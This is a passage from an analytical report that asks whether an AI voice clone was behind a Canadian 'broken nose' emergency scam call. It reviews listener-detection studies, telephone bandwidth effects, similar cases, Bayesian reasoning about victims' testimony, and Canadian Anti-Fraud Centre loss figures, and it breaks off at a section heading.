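The experiment differs from McCaw's call in ways that could make a cloned voice either easier or harder to detect. Most of the responses came from listeners who could not name the speaker, whereas McCaw has known her brother's voice for years. How much familiarity helps is a question for listening experiments. But the listeners had just heard the real voice and knew they had to compare, while McCaw had only her memory and no reason to compare anything.

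A scammer may have only a poor recording to work with. Xiang and colleagues tested cloning from noisy, echoing and unclear samples, the unclear ones being mostly distorted, telephone-like speech. On those unclear samples, their own system scored a similarity of 0.765, and the other systems ranged from about 0.44 to 0.77. These scores are only a rough guide because there were no clean recordings of the same speakers to compare against, but they suggest that a poor sample hampers some systems much more than others.

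The bigger gap is that the sample rarely includes distressed speech, since few people have posted ten seconds of themselves crying or shouting. Distress raises the pitch of a voice, tightens the throat and breaks up the rhythm. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E carried over the emotion and room echo of its sample, so a system of that kind would tend to produce a cheerful Mike from a cheerful holiday video. Newer models accept instructions about emotion, along with tags that insert a laugh, cough, sigh or breath at a chosen point. But if the sample contains no sighs, the model has to work one out from other people's speech, and the result may be convincing without sounding like Mike's own sigh.

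However long the voice sample is, the scammer or a chatbot has to supply the words. That includes any habits of speech a sister might recognise as her brother's, such as a nickname, a favourite swear word or the way he gets to the point. Better cloning software won't change this, but a caller who had read enough of the brother's messages could imitate some of these habits. If a lawyer soon takes over the call, the sister may have little time to notice that they are missing.

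### What a phone line hides

Researchers judge cloned voices on clean audio, usually through headphones or with software. Systems such as dots.tts and JoyAI-Voice 2.0 produce audio at 48,000 samples a second, which can hold frequencies up to 24,000 hertz. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, so most of that range would be lost on a call.

The lost range includes much of the hiss in "s" and "f", the airy part of a breath, and some of the frequencies where synthetic speech has faults. Xiang and colleagues, for example, added a component to their training to reduce stripe-like artefacts at high frequencies. A listener on an old-fashioned phone line would not have heard faults above the cutoff.

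Hu and colleagues converted real speech into tokens and back with seven tokenizers. They scored the results with PESQ, a standard measure of how closely processed speech matches the original, using one version for the telephone frequency range and another for a wider range. All seven tokenizers scored better in the telephone range. Qwen3-TTS's own tokenizer scored 3.68 out of a possible 4.55 there and 3.21 out of 4.64 in the wider range. This is only a rough guide, because the two scales aren't strictly comparable and the test covered only the tokenizer, but the damage does seem smaller over a telephone.

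Many mobile calls now use a wider band, up to about 7,000 hertz, and would hide less. Nobody has said which kind of call McCaw received. On either kind, a listener could still notice a long pause before each answer, a slightly wrong accent or a phrase her brother would never use.

A narrowband phone line also helps a human impersonator. It removes some of the detail that distinguishes one man's voice from another's, and people are used to relatives sounding slightly different on the phone. Poor sound on McCaw's call would therefore have made both a human impersonator and a voice clone more plausible, without favouring the clone.

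## How well people can tell a copied voice from a real one

Most listening experiments test whether people can tell a machine-generated voice from a human one, but McCaw had to judge whether the caller was her brother, Mike. These are different tasks, because a human caller could be an impersonator, and a clone can sound perfectly human without sounding like Mike. Most people probably wouldn't think to check for a machine while a relative was describing a broken nose.

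Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both abilities, with a separate group of listeners for each. They used recordings of 220 people in the United States and cloned each voice with a cheap commercial service from two of that person's recordings. The real clips averaged about five seconds.

In the identity test, 304 listeners heard two clips in a row, with different words in each, and decided whether one person had spoken both. Nobody told them some voices were synthetic. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for two real people with similar voices, so the listeners were not just answering "same person" every time.

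In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones, even though they had heard two labelled examples of each kind beforehand and had nothing else to focus on.

### Measuring how well listeners spot a machine

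A percentage of clones caught means little by itself. A listener who calls every voice AI catches all the clones and is no use to anyone. Psychologists separate ability from suspicion with a number called the discriminability index, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of synthetic voices that a listener calls AI, and $F$ is the false alarm rate, the share of real voices that the listener calls AI. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1.

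Barrington's listeners called 60.8% of the clones AI, so $H$ is 0.608. They were right about 67.4% of the real voices and therefore called the other 32.6% AI, so $F$ is 0.326. The bell curve gives $z(0.608) = 0.27$ and $z(0.326) = -0.45$, and

$$d' = 0.27 - (-0.45) = 0.72$$

A d′ of 0 means that the listener can't tell the two kinds of voice apart. Someone who labels 90% of both clones and real voices as AI scores 0, despite catching most of the clones. A listener who favors neither answer is right about 64% of the time with a d′ of 0.72, and 84% of the time with a d′ of 2.

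*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) repeated a large test from 2021 and found that people had become more likely to call a real voice fake. They were right about 64.1% of genuine recordings, down from 72.7%, but were only about as good at catching fakes as before, at 71.2% compared with 72.9%. Unlike the hit rate, the index reflects the drop in accuracy on genuine recordings.

How well people can spot a cloned voice also depends on the kind of speech. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played 80 clips of about ten seconds to 28 native Spanish speakers. Half the clips were real, and each of the others was a clone speaking the same words as one of the real ones. The listeners were far better at telling them apart in Spanish interviews than in Spanish audiobooks. The d′ values in this table are approximate because they are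 calculated from each experiment's average percentages.

| Experiment | Fake voices called AI | Real voices called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 test, as given in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.2 |
| *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeat | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish interviews | 71.1% | 22.5% | 1.3 |
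| López-Jareño and colleagues, Spanish audiobooks | 51.4% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

Barrington and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small follow-up with 30 people. Median accuracy was 57% for clips of people reading aloud and 77% for clips of people answering a question in their own words. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers couldn't fully separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. They suggest that a suspicious listener could ask open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. This is sensible against text-to-speech, which has to generate the hesitations and half-finished words of ordinary talk, but it would help less against voice conversion, where a human caller supplies them.

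### The scam-call experiment

Most of these tests use clips unrelated to fraud, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used four short scam openings: a compromised bank account, a call from a tax office, a lottery win and a game-show prize. Two synthetic voices and two human speakers delivered them, once calmly and once urgently, which made 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two Americans judged all of them.

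The listeners got 37.5% right, and their average d′, a measure of how well they could tell the two kinds of voice apart, was close to zero. Six of the eight synthetic clips sounded human to most listeners, and five of the eight human clips sounded artificial to most.

Listeners could also answer "unsure", and the researchers counted every such answer as a mistake, so the paper overstates the result when it describes 37.5% as reliably worse than chance. The clip-by-clip results imply that roughly 12% to 21% of the answers were "unsure". Without those, the listeners were right somewhere between 42% and 47% of the time, which is a little worse than chance. The d′ near zero is a better summary of the result, which is that these listeners couldn't hear the difference between copied and real voices.

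The experiment involved only 22 people and four voices, a small basis for any general claim, and the human speakers were reading a script, which may have made them sound stiff. The synthetic voices were stock voices from a commercial catalogue that didn't imitate anyone, so listeners weren't comparing them with a relative's voice. The experiment therefore shows that an unfamiliar synthetic voice can pass for a human stranger's in the first seconds of a scam call, but not whether McCaw would have accepted a synthetic version of Mike's voice.

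Listeners said they took "um", pauses and audible breaths as signs of a human, and smoothness or a flat tone as signs of a machine. The researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into the script for both kinds of voice, so these words could not help listeners tell them apart. Many people were "very confident" in wrong answers. However, López-Jareño and colleagues found that their most confident listeners were also the most accurate, at least in Spanish. In Barrington's study, the worst performers also commonly relied on breathing, while the best paid more attention to the pace of speech.

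There is also little sign that general awareness helps. Nine of Bhatti's 22 listeners had taken part in cybersecurity training, and they misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16, compared with 10 for the whole group. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief practice with AI voices changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

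In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded synthetic. When the whole recording was synthetic, people detected it less often than chance would predict, yet they still rated synthetic and real speech differently for qualities such as expressiveness and clarity. People seem to notice differences without recognizing them as signs of synthetic speech. Someone might find a caller's voice slightly flat, for example, without suspecting that a machine produced it.

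*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve earlier studies and found that people's accuracy mostly fell between 60% and 80%, with a few results well below 50%. The choice of cloning software alone could shift accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points, so an average from one experiment is a poor guide to how well people would detect clones made with a different tool. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners were consistently biased towards calling clones human, even in a test that asked them to look for fakes.

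### Judging whether two voices belong to one person

People often fail to recognise that two recordings come from the same speaker, even when both are real. A person's voice varies enough from one occasion to the next that listeners who don't know the speaker can easily think they are hearing two people.

Differences between recordings help to explain why Barrington's listeners found the task easier than those in VIPBench, Tang and Groh's large test of public figures' voices. VIPBench listeners recognized two real clips as the same person only 69% of the time when the clips came from different interviews or podcasts, perhaps made years apart. When both clips came from a single recording, the figure rose to 91%. Barrington's volunteers had recorded all their clips for one project, on their own equipment, and the clones copied voices from those same recordings. McCaw had only memories of other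 conversations to go on, which is more like comparing clips from different recordings.

In VIPBench, listeners were 2.7 times as likely to answer "same" for the real person as for a similar-sounding stranger (69% against 26%), but only 1.2 times as likely as for the clone (69% against 59%). Recognizing a caller's voice is therefore moderately good evidence that the caller isn't a stranger speaking in their own voice, but almost no evidence that the voice isn't a copy.

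Tang and Groh blended pairs of cloned voices in different proportions and asked listeners whether each blend sounded like one of the two speakers. About 24% of answers were "same" when that speaker contributed a tenth of the blend or less, 37% when the blend was about even, and 55% when the voice was entirely the speaker's clone. The share rose gradually, with no point at which the voice suddenly became recognisable. A mediocre clone, or a human impersonator who sounds a bit like the brother, may therefore convince some listeners and not others.

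### Listeners who know the speaker

Tang and Groh's summary of earlier research treats recognising a familiar voice and matching two unfamiliar ones as different tasks. People who know a voice draw on long-term memory and are less likely to mistake varied recordings of one person for two people. *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence that the brain represents the voices of people we know personally more distinctly. This is good reason to expect McCaw to be harder to fool than an online volunteer. But she may still fail to reject a copy of Mike's voice, even if she is good at recognising the real one, because the copy contains many of the features she uses to recognise him.

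Few studies have directly tested whether knowing a voice helps people tell a real one from a copy, and their results conflict. López-Jareño and colleagues asked listeners whether they knew the voice of each Spanish celebrity in the interviews. Listeners told real from artificial with 76.7% accuracy for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. López-Jareño and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 200 people that found accuracy of around 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones. Knowing a television host's voice is different from knowing a brother's, so we can't conclude much about families from either result.

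According to Gohsen and colleagues, a team led by Barnekow cloned a university professor's voice, and students who knew the professor correctly recognised the clone as fake in only 37% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the possible answers included "rather real", "rather fake" and "no idea", so 50% may not be the right benchmark for guessing.

In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seventeen Mandarin speakers heard pairs of short sentences from two women they knew and two they didn't, and judged whether the same person had spoken both. They were right on 92% of pairs of real clips and 85% of pairs that combined a real clip with a synthetic one. The researchers counted a speaker and her clone as the same person, so a "correct" answer on the mixed pairs apparently means that the listener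 accepted the clone. Knowing the speaker made no significant difference to accuracy, but listeners responded about a tenth of a second faster to voices they knew. They also gave those voices lower similarity ratings, which the researchers take as a sign of finer discrimination.

*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* describes a study in which researchers recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of those people rated their own voice, their friend's voice and the clones of both, and 47 strangers rated the same clips. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the real recordings. The people who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings on these traits, or at best about equal. They liked a clone better the more it sounded to them like the person. Friends can apparently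 hear that a clone is missing something strangers don't know to listen for.

In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online video creator and played it to 65 followers. Several recognised the voice and pointed out where it differed from the original. But the study was about impressions of personality, the character's stiff face distracted people, and the participants could take their time.

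None of these listeners thought a friend was in trouble. The experiment closest to McCaw's call, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), staged scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination of voice and number "highly persuasive" in getting people to do what the caller asked, and participants in both roles thought it would work especially well in a family emergency.

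Seven pairs are enough to show that a clone can fool someone who knows the speaker, but far too few to estimate how often. The cloned voice was also paired with a trusted number, so the experiment can't show how much the voice contributed. No published study seems to have tested brothers, sisters or grandparents in larger numbers, over an ordinary phone line, without warning them. Such a study would be difficult to run because it would mean frightening people on purpose. Familiarity seems to help people notice flaws in a clone when they are listening for them, but it is still unknown whether it helps when they aren't.

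### Mistaking a stranger for a relative

Emergency scammers fooled people long before they had cloning software, which suggests that listeners don't check voices very closely during a conversation. Experiments on "change deafness" support this. In *Change Deafness* (2003), Vitevitch had people repeat a list of words heard through headphones and changed the voice halfway through. At least 40% didn't notice.

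Fenn and colleagues (2011) tested this over the telephone in *When Less Is Heard than Meets the Ear*. An experimenter phoned participants, and partway through the conversation another person secretly took over. Few participants noticed. Those told to listen for a change did better, so the difference was audible. In memory tests afterwards, participants remembered only the rough character of the two voices. During an ordinary conversation, people attend mainly to what the other person is saying.

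These participants were talking to strangers, and it is easier to miss a switch between two strangers than to mistake a stranger for a brother. Still, the experiments suggest that McCaw was not necessarily comparing the caller's voice with Mike's throughout the call. If she thought she recognised him in the first few seconds, she may have stopped judging the voice and started listening to the story.

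A name given at the start makes that early recognition more likely. None of the experiments described here tested this directly by having a stranger claim to be a listener's relative, but simple arithmetic shows why a name could outweigh a doubtful voice. Suppose that one in 1,000 callers who tell McCaw they are Mike is lying. (The number is made up, and the true one is probably smaller.) VIPBench listeners answered "different" for 31% of real pairs and 74% of pairs of similar-sounding strangers, so a similar-sounding stranger's voice is about 2.4 times as likely as the real one to sound wrong. If the voice sounds wrong to McCaw, the chance that the caller is lying rises to about one in 420, so she would nearly always be right to assume that Mike had a cold.

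McCaw surely recognizes her brother's voice better than a VIPBench listener would, and if she were sure the voice was wrong, a scam would be even more likely. A request to hand cash to a courier ought to be much stronger evidence of a scam than anything odd in the voice. But by the time the request came, she already believed she knew who was in trouble.

The number on the screen can also lead people to expect a particular caller. For *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) made ten kinds of phishing call to 3,000 people at a university who did not know about the study. A spoofed caller ID made people significantly more likely to give up their Social Security numbers. The calls did not imitate a familiar voice, so the result concerns trust in a caller rather than voice recognition.

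### Stress and distraction

Experiments so far offer little support for the idea that frightened people are worse at judging a voice. Gohsen and colleagues played real and cloned newsreaders to 30 people, who some of the time also did a light memory task, comparing each item with the one before. The task did not generally make them worse at spotting clones. In a second experiment, the listeners watched related news footage as the audio played, and they did better. Erscoi and Kinnunen tried to influence their listeners' feelings before the test, and also varied the instructions and the labels that told people where a recording came from. None of the three had an overall effect on accuracy.

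A memory exercise is much less frightening than hearing that your brother will spend the night in jail. The listeners in both experiments also knew that some of the voices were fake, and they kept listening for signs of it even when distracted. Fear may stop people from questioning the voice in the first place. If so, a test that begins by asking whether a voice is real will miss the effect, because it prompts listeners to consider something they might not have considered on a real call.

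### Does age make a difference?

The evidence on age is mixed. In a 2022 experiment by Müller and colleagues, summarised in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), deepfakes fooled older participants more often than younger ones. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of the listener's age in either of their tests. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* found little association between age and the ability to detect fakes, and an advantage of only about four percentage points for people who rated themselves as computer experts.

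*VoiceMorph* (2025) gradually blended people's own voices with someone else's. Older participants accepted more of the other voice before they stopped recognising themselves. The study had only 21 participants, so this result is at most suggestive. Recognising one's own voice is also an unusual task, because people normally hear it partly through the bones of the skull.

The larger problem is that few listeners were old. Barrington's listeners ranged in age from 18 to 77 but averaged 35. López-Jareño and colleagues left age out of their analysis because half of their participants were 27 or younger. Of the 1,258 VIPBench listeners who filled in a questionnaire, six were 65 or older. Hearing loss becomes common around that age and affects high frequencies first, so it could make a clone's faults harder to hear, but six people are too few to show whether it does.

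## Whether AI was used in this case, and how often it is

Three other Canadians told reporters very similar stories in the eleven months before McCaw told hers. For The Suburban, a local newspaper, Goldenberg (2025) interviewed a woman from Hampstead, a Montreal suburb, who thought the caller was her son, who lives in Toronto. In March 2026, Global News spoke to Eric Sauvageau, 60, who thought his son Sam was calling from a courthouse. The third victim is the father in Foran's June story, whom CTV calls Neil.

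| Case | Sum lost | Who first said the name | Injury claimed | The victim on the voice | Who collected the cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampstead, September 2025 | About $4,000 | Possibly the victim | Broken nose | "exactly his voice", but "a bit muffled" | A driver sent by the "lawyer" |
| Montreal, March 2026 | Just under $19,000 | Not reported | Broken nose | "totally sounded like Sam's voice" | Two couriers |
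| Neil, Ontario, June 2026 | $6,000 | The victim | None reported | "it was his voice" | An Uber driver |
| McCaw, Smiths Falls, August 2026 | $12,250 | The caller | Broken nose | "It sounded like my brother" | A courier |

All four victims then spoke to a supposed lawyer, and all four paid in cash. Three of the callers claimed a broken nose, and the one in Montreal used it to explain why he sounded "a little funny". The Hampstead caller and Neil's caller both said they were in trouble for using a phone while driving. Sauvageau and McCaw each made two payments. The callers shared so many details that they were probably working from one script or close copies of it. At least one crew seems to have reused its material, because when the Hampstead woman called the real Montreal lawyer whose name the fake one had used, he told her that somebody else had contacted him about a similar call.

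At least two of the victims could not see the caller's number, because the Hampstead woman's phone has no caller ID and Sauvageau's call came from a private number. The Hampstead caller also said he didn't have his phone or wallet, which would have explained an unfamiliar number if she had seen one.

Scammers can use the same script with or without voice-cloning software, so the shared story doesn't show whether they used AI in this case. But some details fit one explanation better than the other.

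### Evidence for a clone

Cloning software is easy to get. Cao (2026), in *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list*, quotes Xu Hao, a Beijing lawyer, as saying that fraudsters can take speech from a short-video site and choose from many programs online. A crew that already pays for lists of phone numbers and incomes could add a voice tool at little cost. Cloning was possible in all four cases, but that is not evidence that anyone did it.

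McCaw's caller also got the name right. To clone Mike's voice, the scammers would have had to know who Mike was and find a recording of him, and a caller who opens with "it's Mike" may have done that research. But he may not have known that McCaw had a brother named Mike. In the words Foran quotes, the caller never says he is her brother. Another woman who heard that name from a man in trouble might have thought of a son, a cousin or a colleague. McCaw thought of her brother and asked Mike what was wrong, and the caller could have carried on from there.

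The victims were also certain the callers were who they claimed to be. "The voice and intonation, I don't know how they did it," the Hampstead woman said. Sauvageau already knew about the grandparent scam and still believed the caller.

The best witness account suggesting that a scammer used voice software comes from CTV News Toronto's *Ontario man out $8K in scam that uses AI to mimic voices*, published in August 2023. A man in Vaughan, north of Toronto, paid $8,000 believing he was bailing out a friend he was planning to go fishing with. When the scammers asked for more, he called the friend and learned it was a scam. The scammer phoned again, and the man said he knew it wasn't his friend. "There was a pause and then it went to his normal voice," he told CTV. He concluded that the caller had been using AI and had stopped.

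Most victims can only compare a caller's voice with their memory of someone else's, but this man heard one caller use two voices in the same conversation. Switching off voice-conversion software would cause that change, and the pause fits too. But a human impersonator would also stop pretending once caught, and might pause first. The man also said the caller's mannerisms were "identical" to his friend's. Voice conversion keeps much of the caller's own rhythm and habits, so the software alone would not explain that. The caller could have studied the friend, or the man could have imagined the likeness because he expected to hear it.

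### Evidence for a human impersonator

The caller's claim of a broken nose is moderate evidence against cloning, because a caller with a near-perfect copy of Mike's voice would not need to excuse how he sounded. It is only moderate evidence because a clone can also have faults to excuse, and scammers who bought cloning software might keep using an excuse that had always worked.

Neil's call is harder to explain by voice cloning. The caller let Neil supply the name Brian, which anyone who had cloned Brian's voice would already have known. The scammers might have known the name and still asked "Do you know who this is?" to win Neil's trust, but if they didn't know whom he would name, they could not have prepared a clone. The Hampstead woman may also have supplied her son's name. Even so, the video caption on Foran's June article states that Neil's caller sounded like his son "because the voice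 had been cloned using AI", a firmer claim than CTV made about McCaw.

Before voice cloning was cheap and easy, victims also described callers as sounding right. CTV News Toronto's *Toronto senior loses $7,500 in grandparent scam*, from 2021, reports on a grandmother who told the caller that he didn't sound like her grandson. He said he had a cold, and she paid. Afterwards she said, "Everything sounded absolutely dead-on." She probably meant the whole story and not only the voice, but that was her impression even though she had noticed the problem with his voice during the call.

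In the same article, Detective Ben Adams of the Hamilton police says several grandparents told him the callers sounded like their grandchild. He thought the criminals had combed obituaries and social media for names and ages. Nobody in the article mentions AI. Voice-cloning software existed in 2021, so a few of those callers could have used it, but Microsoft's VALL-E, which can clone a voice from a three-second sample, was still more than a year away.

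The Montreal police have taken the most careful public position. A spokesperson would not discuss Sauvageau's case but told Global News that some victims report voices that sound like loved ones, and that some people suspect AI but this is hard to confirm. That is plausible, because after a typical call the police have only a frightened person's memory of a voice and perhaps a phone number, neither of which can show whether the voice came from a program.

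### People who were not fooled

Reporters interview people who lost money. Someone who doubts a supposed grandson's voice and hangs up has no loss to report and may soon forget the call. Because of this selection effect, news coverage leaves out nearly everyone who thought the voice was wrong.

A human impersonator who sounds right to only one person in fifty can leave behind a set of victims who are all certain about the voice. Suppose a crew without software calls 1,000 people, and 20 of them believe the caller and pay. A reporter who interviews any of the 20 will probably hear that the voice was just like the grandson's. If a second crew uses cloning software and gets money from 100 out of 1,000 people, a reporter will hear the same thing from its victims. Fewer people hung up on the second crew, but a reporter can't learn that by interviewing victims.

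This is plausible because police found hundreds of call sheets in the Vermont case, and a caller with that many people to try can succeed even if the voice doesn't fool most of them.

Memory may add to the effect. A person who has given thousands of dollars to a stranger has a reason to remember the voice as flawless, since a perfect imitation makes the mistake easier to accept. The Hampstead woman called her own behaviour "pathetic", and Sauvageau said he felt like an idiot. They may still be right about what they heard.

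Selection can also favour the cloning explanation, because if cloned voices fool more people per call, they will account for a larger share of victims than of calls. Wang Bin, a senior judge at China's Supreme People's Court, told Cao that scams using AI copies of relatives have a higher success rate than traditional ones. Cao's article gives no figures, but if Wang is right, a small number of crews with the software could cause many of the losses.

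### How much "it sounded like him" is worth

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing a probability when new evidence arrives, and it gives a way to put the two effects together. Let $C$ mean that the caller used a clone, $H$ that the caller was a human impersonator, and $E$ that the victim says the voice sounded like the relative. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(H\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid H)}$$

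The left side is the odds of a clone after hearing the victim's testimony. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. The second, called the likelihood ratio, is how much more often victims of clones give such testimony than victims of human impersonators do. A ratio of 1 would mean the testimony doesn't help tell the two apart.

All the inputs below are invented, because nobody has published real ones. If scammers use clones in 5% of emergency-scam calls and succeed at the same rates as the two imaginary crews, 10% with a clone and 2% without, then 50 of every 1,000 calls use a clone and produce 5 victims, while the other 950 produce 19. The probability that any one victim heard a clone is therefore 5 in 24, or about 21%.

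Now suppose that 95% of clone victims say the voice sounded like the relative, and that 80% of the other victims say so too. The second figure is high because people who thought the voice was wrong have mostly hung up already. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and the new odds are

$$\frac{5}{19}\times 1.19\approx 0.31$$

which is a probability of about 24%. In this example, learning that the victim paid raises the chance of a clone from 5% to 21%, and learning that the voice convinced her raises it by only another three points.

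Other starting guesses lead to very different answers, but the testimony changes each one only a little. Someone who thinks clones are behind half of all losses should move from 50% to 54%, and someone who thinks they are behind 1% should move to about 1.2%.

"That was his voice" would be stronger evidence of cloning if reporters asked everyone who got a call. In VIPBench, the listening test with public figures' voices, people accepted 59% of clones and 26% of similar-sounding strangers, a ratio of about 2.3. If impersonators are about as good as those strangers, hearing "that was his voice" from a randomly chosen call recipient should raise the estimated chance of a clone from the hypothetical 5% to about 11%. Reporters lose most of that information when they interview only victims.

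Details about how the call went can be better evidence of cloning than how closely the voice matched. If callers audibly changed voice when confronted in 30% of clone calls and 10% of human ones, the Vaughan man's account would raise the chance of a clone from 21% to 44%. If human impersonators asked the target to guess who was calling three times as often as callers with clones did, Neil's account would lower the chance from 21% to about 8%. McCaw's caller offered the name himself, which suggests a clone, but also claimed a broken nose, which suggests a human impersonator, and it is hard to say which detail should count for more.

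### Looking for a proven case

A recording, a seized computer or expert evidence in court could establish whether AI was used in a particular case. There seems to be no public proof of that kind for any family-emergency scam, though several cases come close or appear to.

A Chinese court has found that callers used AI. Chen's (2025) report for Chinese state television, *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗*, describes three elderly people in Huangshi, Hubei province, who each gave 20,000 yuan (about US$2,750) to a man who came to their homes in April 2025. All three said they had heard their own grandson on the phone. At one home, the man called the "grandson" again so the grandmother could hear him herself.

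The man the court convicted, surnamed Wu, was only the collector. A friend had offered him at least 1,500 yuan a day to pick up cash, which he left in out-of-the-way spots for people he didn't know. The callers were abroad. The judge who heads the court's criminal division told Chen that the court believed the gang had used AI to imitate the grandsons because the callers had posed as them and the real grandsons had never phoned. Chen mentions no recording or device. The real grandson never phones in any emergency scam, including those from decades ago, so the callers could still have been human impersonators.

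Cao's English-language article presents the inference as fact, describing the voice as a clone "generated by cutting-edge artificial intelligence". Cao also describes a Beijing woman who lost 80,000 yuan to a supposed grandson, a case in which police detained eight suspects. The Beijing police do say that scammers use AI to mimic grandchildren. Arresting a whole group might well lead police to cloning software, but Cao does not report what they found in the Beijing case.

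Lu's *China phone crooks use AI-cloning for scam* describes a case from the same province as the Huangshi one, in which police said an AI-generated version of a grandson had tricked an elderly woman. According to the headline, the fraudsters make crank calls to get real voices to copy. Scammers who work this way could call a relative and record a few seconds of his speech instead of finding a recording online. The lack of any known public recording of Mike would therefore not rule out a clone.

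Incident databases are no more reliable than the news stories they collect. *AI-Generated Voice Used in Scam Call to Defraud Elderly Woman in Germany* (2025) is an entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Callers in the Bavarian town of Lichtenfels posed as the woman's daughter, said she had caused a fatal accident and demanded €45,000. According to the entry, the case was labelled as AI because the news article explicitly said the voices were AI fakes. The label doesn't show how the journalist or the police knew this.

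The AI Incident Database also has an entry for the Vermont prosecution, *Incident 973*, which says that the Montreal ring "allegedly" used AI-cloned voices of grandchildren. The entry shows the opening lines of six reports, from outlets including NPR and the New York Times. None of those lines mentions AI, and neither did the prosecutors' announcements. The full articles may mention it. If they don't, the database has classified the best-documented grandparent scam in North America as an AI case without any evidence from the investigation. The case may still show whether the ring used AI, because police entered the call centres while people were making calls and could have examined the equipment.

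Stronger evidence comes from Taiwan, but for another kind of fraud. *A Taipei Fraud Ring Trained an AI* (Bhatia, 2026), published on the website of a company that sells deepfake detection, describes the indictment of 57 people on September 2, 2026. Prosecutors say that the ring's own software engineer built a voice-changing program and trained it on the voices of 22 female employees so that men could phone victims as women. The ring began operating in 2022, reached more than 20,000 people and took at least NT$900 million. If the charges are true, organised fraudsters can build live voice conversion into an ordinary phone operation. But these were romance scams, and the victims had never met the women they thought they were talking to, so the ring never had to copy a voice that the listener already knew.

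### What Canadians report losing

Canada's fraud statistics don't show how common cloned-voice calls are. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre groups its published loss totals by the story the fraudster told, without separating calls that used AI. The totals do put an upper limit on how large the reported problem can be.

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Top 10 frauds in 2025* counts more than 112,000 reports and $704 million in losses for the year, up from 108,878 reports and $638 million in 2024, according to the centre's *Fraud Prevention Month 2025* (2025). Investment fraud made up half of the 2025 losses, at $351 million. Emergency scams are not in the top ten by loss, where prize scams rank tenth with $5.7 million, or by number of reports, where relationship scams rank tenth with 1,093. If the centre still tracks emergency scams as a separate type, Canadians reported losing less than $5.7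 million to them, under 1% of total losses.

That would be a clear fall from a few years earlier:

| Period | Reported emergency-scam losses | Reported losses to all fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.4 million | $380 million |
| 2022 | $9.2 million to $9.4 million | $530 million |
| First half of 2023 | $9.2 million | not given |
| 2025 | Less than $5.7 million | $704 million |

The figures for 2021 and the lower one for 2022 come from The Meaford Independent's *OPP, RCMP, and CAFC Raise Awareness*, which published a police announcement from early 2023. Ontario accounted for more than $5.4 million of the 2022 losses, compared with $1.1 million for Alberta. The higher figure for 2022 and the one for 2023 come from Sarnia News Today's *Losses due to Grandparent and Emergency scams expected to top last year* (2023). The two totals for 2022 probably differ because some victims reported late.

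Reported losses from this fraud have not consistently risen as voice-cloning software improved, which would be expected if cheap cloning were driving it. They roughly quadrupled between 2021 and 2022, before any research paper had described cloning a voice from three seconds of audio. The increase may have begun in the autumn of 2021. CTV News Toronto reported losses of $1,525,094 for January to September of that year, which leaves nearly $900,000 of the year's total for the last three months, compared with an average of about $500,000 in each earlier quarter. The first half of 2023 fits the cloning explanation better, since victims lost about as much in those six months as in all of 2022. But in 2025, when the software was better, cheaper and easier to find, reported losses for the whole year were well below those for the first half of 2023.

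Police also broke up the Montreal group in Project Sharp and raided the call centres in the Vermont case in 2024, and years of warnings may have made people more suspicious, so cloning could have become more common while the scam as a whole shrank. The totals don't rule that out, but they don't support the idea that voice software has caused a wave of emergency scams in Canada.

The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's latest summary, *Fraud Trends* (2026), doesn't show a wave of emergency scams either. It reports losses of about $351 million for the first six months of 2026, almost exactly half of the 2025 total. It highlights five kinds of fraud, including investment fraud, spear phishing (targeted messages that often impersonate an executive or supplier) and extortion, but not emergency scams. Their absence is weaker evidence than absence from a ranked list would be, because the centre chose the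 five partly for how they had changed since 2025. The figures also don't cover McCaw's loss, which happened at the end of July.

### What a reported loss measures

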